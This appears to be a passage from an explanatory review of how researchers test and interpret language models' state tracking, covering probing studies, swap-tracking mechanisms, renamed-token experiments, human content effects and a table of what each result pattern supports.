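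Reasoning also changes where the tracking takes place. If a model writes the full list of open boxes after each step, the text contains the current state, and the model only has to update the last line. Tang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps in a similar way, by dividing a long problem into short stretches. A test of whether a model can track state with the help of written notes should allow them. Testing what the model can do internally is a different measurement and requires preventing such notes.

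### What happens inside the model

The behavioural definition used so far doesn't require the model to keep an internal picture of the boxes and update it at every step. Many people would call tracking "genuine" only if the model did this, but for some problems that would be an odd requirement.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a sequence of changes as a string $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ whose combined effect is

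$$w_1 \circ w_2 \circ \dots \circ w_n.$$

The changes belong to a monoid, a set with a neutral member that changes nothing and a rule $\circ$ that combines any two members into one. The rule is associative, so the result doesn't depend on which neighbours are combined first, but it can depend on their order.

At the easiest level, which includes SitTest, each value changes at most once, so the model doesn't have to combine changes. It can always tell whether BOX-3 has been opened by searching the prompt for a step that opens it. Keeping a running record would also work, but the task doesn't require it.

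#### Gathering the answer at the end

Models may not keep a running record even when objects move in and out of boxes. Tang and colleagues studied this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. They applied the probes at the last word before the answer, after the text had identified which box the question was about.

One set of probes was used to read where each object was across all seven boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, their accuracy for objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30 percent, with chance at about 12 percent. Another set, used to read only whether each object was in the box in question, reached nearly 90 percent, with chance at about 50 percent. The model evidently represented the contents of that box, but the probes found no complete representation of the others.

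Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information about a box in parallel, once the question makes clear what is relevant. If the models had worked through the box's history one step at a time in successive layers, its earlier states should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but the researchers found no such order.

Probes of this kind can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so their failure is weaker evidence than their success. The researchers had better evidence about how the models remove objects. They found an internal marker, attached to the word for a removed object, that made the model less likely to name that object for any box. This explained the errors described earlier, in which an instruction to remove a hat from the wrong box also made the model omit it from the right one. Among cases with this error, erasing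 the marker restored the hat to the answer in 66 percent for CodeLlama-13B and 59 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Erasing it helped less when an object had left one box and later entered another, probably because the model then also has to get the order of the steps right.

#### Two ways to follow swaps

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a series of swaps. For example, if three cups stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two gives B, A, C, and swapping the last two then gives B, C, A. They found that the models differed in which of two methods they learned.

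One method resembles an associative scan. It combines neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combines those, and so on. With eight swaps, the first round leaves four rearrangements, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. The model needs three rounds instead of eight steps, and it never has to work out the order of the cups after the fifth swap, for example.

The other method starts by computing parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. This is easy to compute and rules out half of the answers. Three cups can stand in six orders, but an even number of swaps can lead to only three of them (A B C, B C A and C A B), and an odd number only to the other three. The model then uses something like an associative scan to choose among the remaining three. With parity alone, it would guess right one time in three instead of one in six.

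To tell the parity method from the plain scan, Li and colleagues copied internal activity between runs of the model on different inputs. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* explains that for the parity method, it matters whether the two inputs have the same parity, because inputs that do already share part of their internal state. Models that learned the plain scan tended to learn faster and generalise better to new problems. The researchers could also steer a model towards either method by first training it on a suitable simpler task.

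Tang and colleagues think their results differ from these because the Boxes task names every object it moves. A model can find the objects by searching the text, so it has less need to combine the changes. If that is right, the mechanism depends on the task as well as the model, and there is no single answer to how language models track state.

#### Why renaming can't tell them apart

Suppose we rename the cups. Parity depends only on the number of swaps, and an associative scan depends only on which positions change places, so neither uses the spelling of the names. Searching the text at the end doesn't use it either, as long as the names still match. An exact implementation of any of these methods would therefore get the same scores before and after renaming, and so would a program that updates a table after every step.

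A real model may use a less tidy version of a mechanism, one that depends on particular words. A performance gap between familiar words and invented tokens could then show that the mechanism is sensitive to names, but not which mechanism it is.

Other behavioural tests can distinguish between mechanisms better than renaming, which was not designed for this. If a model gets the parity right but fails to finish the calculation, its wrong answers should mostly be orders with the correct parity. A model that deletes removed objects everywhere should fail on prompts with two hats. In both cases the tester starts with a hypothesis about the mechanism and looks for questions where that mechanism would produce a different answer from the alternatives.

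#### Working out an answer and naming it

A gap may also arise after the model has worked out the answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) tests whether models solve a problem and choose the word for the answer in separate steps. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, using labels shown in the prompt's examples. The labels are "true" and "false" in one version and "cat" and "dog" in another.

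The researchers took one problem for which the model answers "true" and another, with the new labels, for which it answers "dog". They then copied the model's internal activity at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. If the activity contains the answer but not yet the word for it, the model should answer "cat", the new label for "true", in the second run.

With Gemma-7B, copying at early layers mostly left the answer as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to "cat" at least 70 percent of the time for nearly all label sets. At later layers, the output was increasingly "true", which suggests that earlier layers had already determined the word. Results were similar for three other models and for tasks about film reviews and news topics.

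If state tracking works the same way, a model could follow the boxes correctly and lose points only when it has to write P instead of True. The tester could fix this labelling problem with a few worked examples. But the researchers mostly studied cases in which the model was good at the task, and their tasks involved no changes of state. An invented functor such as ZEM also differs from an invented label, because the model needs the functor's definition to understand the question.

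### What success does show

Good scores with invented names can still be evidence against the strong claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues test this claim with rules that make such patterns point away from the right answer, and with prompts that contain no examples to copy. If a model succeeds even some of the time, superficial patterns can't be the whole explanation.

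The hardest task was translation into an invented language written mostly in digits and punctuation. The right answer shares no characters with the prompt, and about 17 rules determine it, including ones for tense, family relationships and word order. Qwen with step-by-step reasoning occasionally got everything right. Its median score was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that the output shares all its short character sequences with the answer key. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Results were much better on an easier version that used ordinary letters, so familiar forms still helped.

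The argument supports its conclusion, because a success like Qwen's in an unfamiliar vocabulary is hard to get by accident, although a failure can have many causes. The researchers searched several large collections of training text and found no sign that the models could have copied the answers. They acknowledge that correct output doesn't show how the models produced it, and they don't claim that the models understand language as people do.

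The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for problems with random names and to GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score on programs with invented operators. Associations with words such as "stack" or with the usual sign for addition can't fully explain these results. If the models translated the new names first, they did so accurately throughout long problems. The score in the renamed condition is more informative here than the gap, because a model that scores 10 percent in both conditions also has a gap of zero.

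### People also prefer familiar content

How well people reason also depends on the subject. In the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, but most people miss the 7. The puzzle becomes much easier when the cards describe people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be an adult. A 16-year-old's card then corresponds to the 7, and it is obvious that someone should check what the 16-year-old is drinking.

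*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on the Wason task and two other kinds of logic problem. Both did better on the Wason task when it had a realistic setting. Both misjudged an argument's logical validity more often when its conclusion was believable but didn't follow, or followed but was hard to believe. On a simpler task about whether one statement implies another, content made little difference to either. Wu and colleagues found a similar bias in all the models they tested. The models did better on logic problems when more of the premises were true in the real world.

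A gap alone doesn't show that a model reasons differently from people. In Lewis and Mitchell's analogy study, people also did worse with unfamiliar symbols once the puzzles became harder. Wu and colleagues expect people to cope with unfamiliar conditions if they have enough time, even if they do worse when rushed. Reasoning models seem similar, since the best of them wrote more when the names were new and lost little accuracy.

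The comparison with people is limited because similar scores can have different causes, and few of the renaming studies tested people in the renamed condition. The right standard also depends on what the result is for. If the question is whether models can reason at all, it is unfair to hold them to a standard that people don't meet. But for a company that wants to use a model to keep its stock records, the relevant comparison is with a database, which works the same whatever its fields are called.

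### What each pattern of results supports

The conclusions below assume that there are enough test cases to rule out chance and that the scoring program reads both vocabularies correctly. "High" means well above what copying or guessing would achieve.

| Result | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| High with familiar words, lower with invented tokens, no further controls | The names contributed to the score in some way |
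| The gap shrinks when the glosses are repeated before the question | Part of the gap came from looking up definitions |
| The gap appears with random strings but not with neutral nouns | The model has trouble with the strings, not with the loss of the familiar meaning |
| An equally large drop occurs when the familiar names stay and something irrelevant changes | The model is sensitive to changes in the prompt, and the gap can't be put down to the names |
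| The model passes the comprehension check and copes with a reversed rule under invented names, but gives the usual answers when familiar names have the reversed rule | The usual meaning of the words overrides the definition in the prompt |
| Higher with invented tokens than with familiar words | The familiar names got in the way, or the new ones were easier to tell apart |
| Low in both versions | The test is too hard to show whether names matter |
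| High in both versions, in a world where label matching or copying works | The model doesn't need the familiar names, but it may not be tracking anything |
| High in both versions, but with much longer reasoning for invented tokens | The model can make up for the missing names at a cost |
| High in both versions and under changed rules, with glosses that have no one-word equivalent and questions that defeat the known shortcuts | The model tracks state in the behavioural sense, for problems of the kind and length tested |
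| Any of these patterns, without evidence from inside the model | No conclusion about whether the model keeps a running state, searches the text at the end or combines the changes in some other way |
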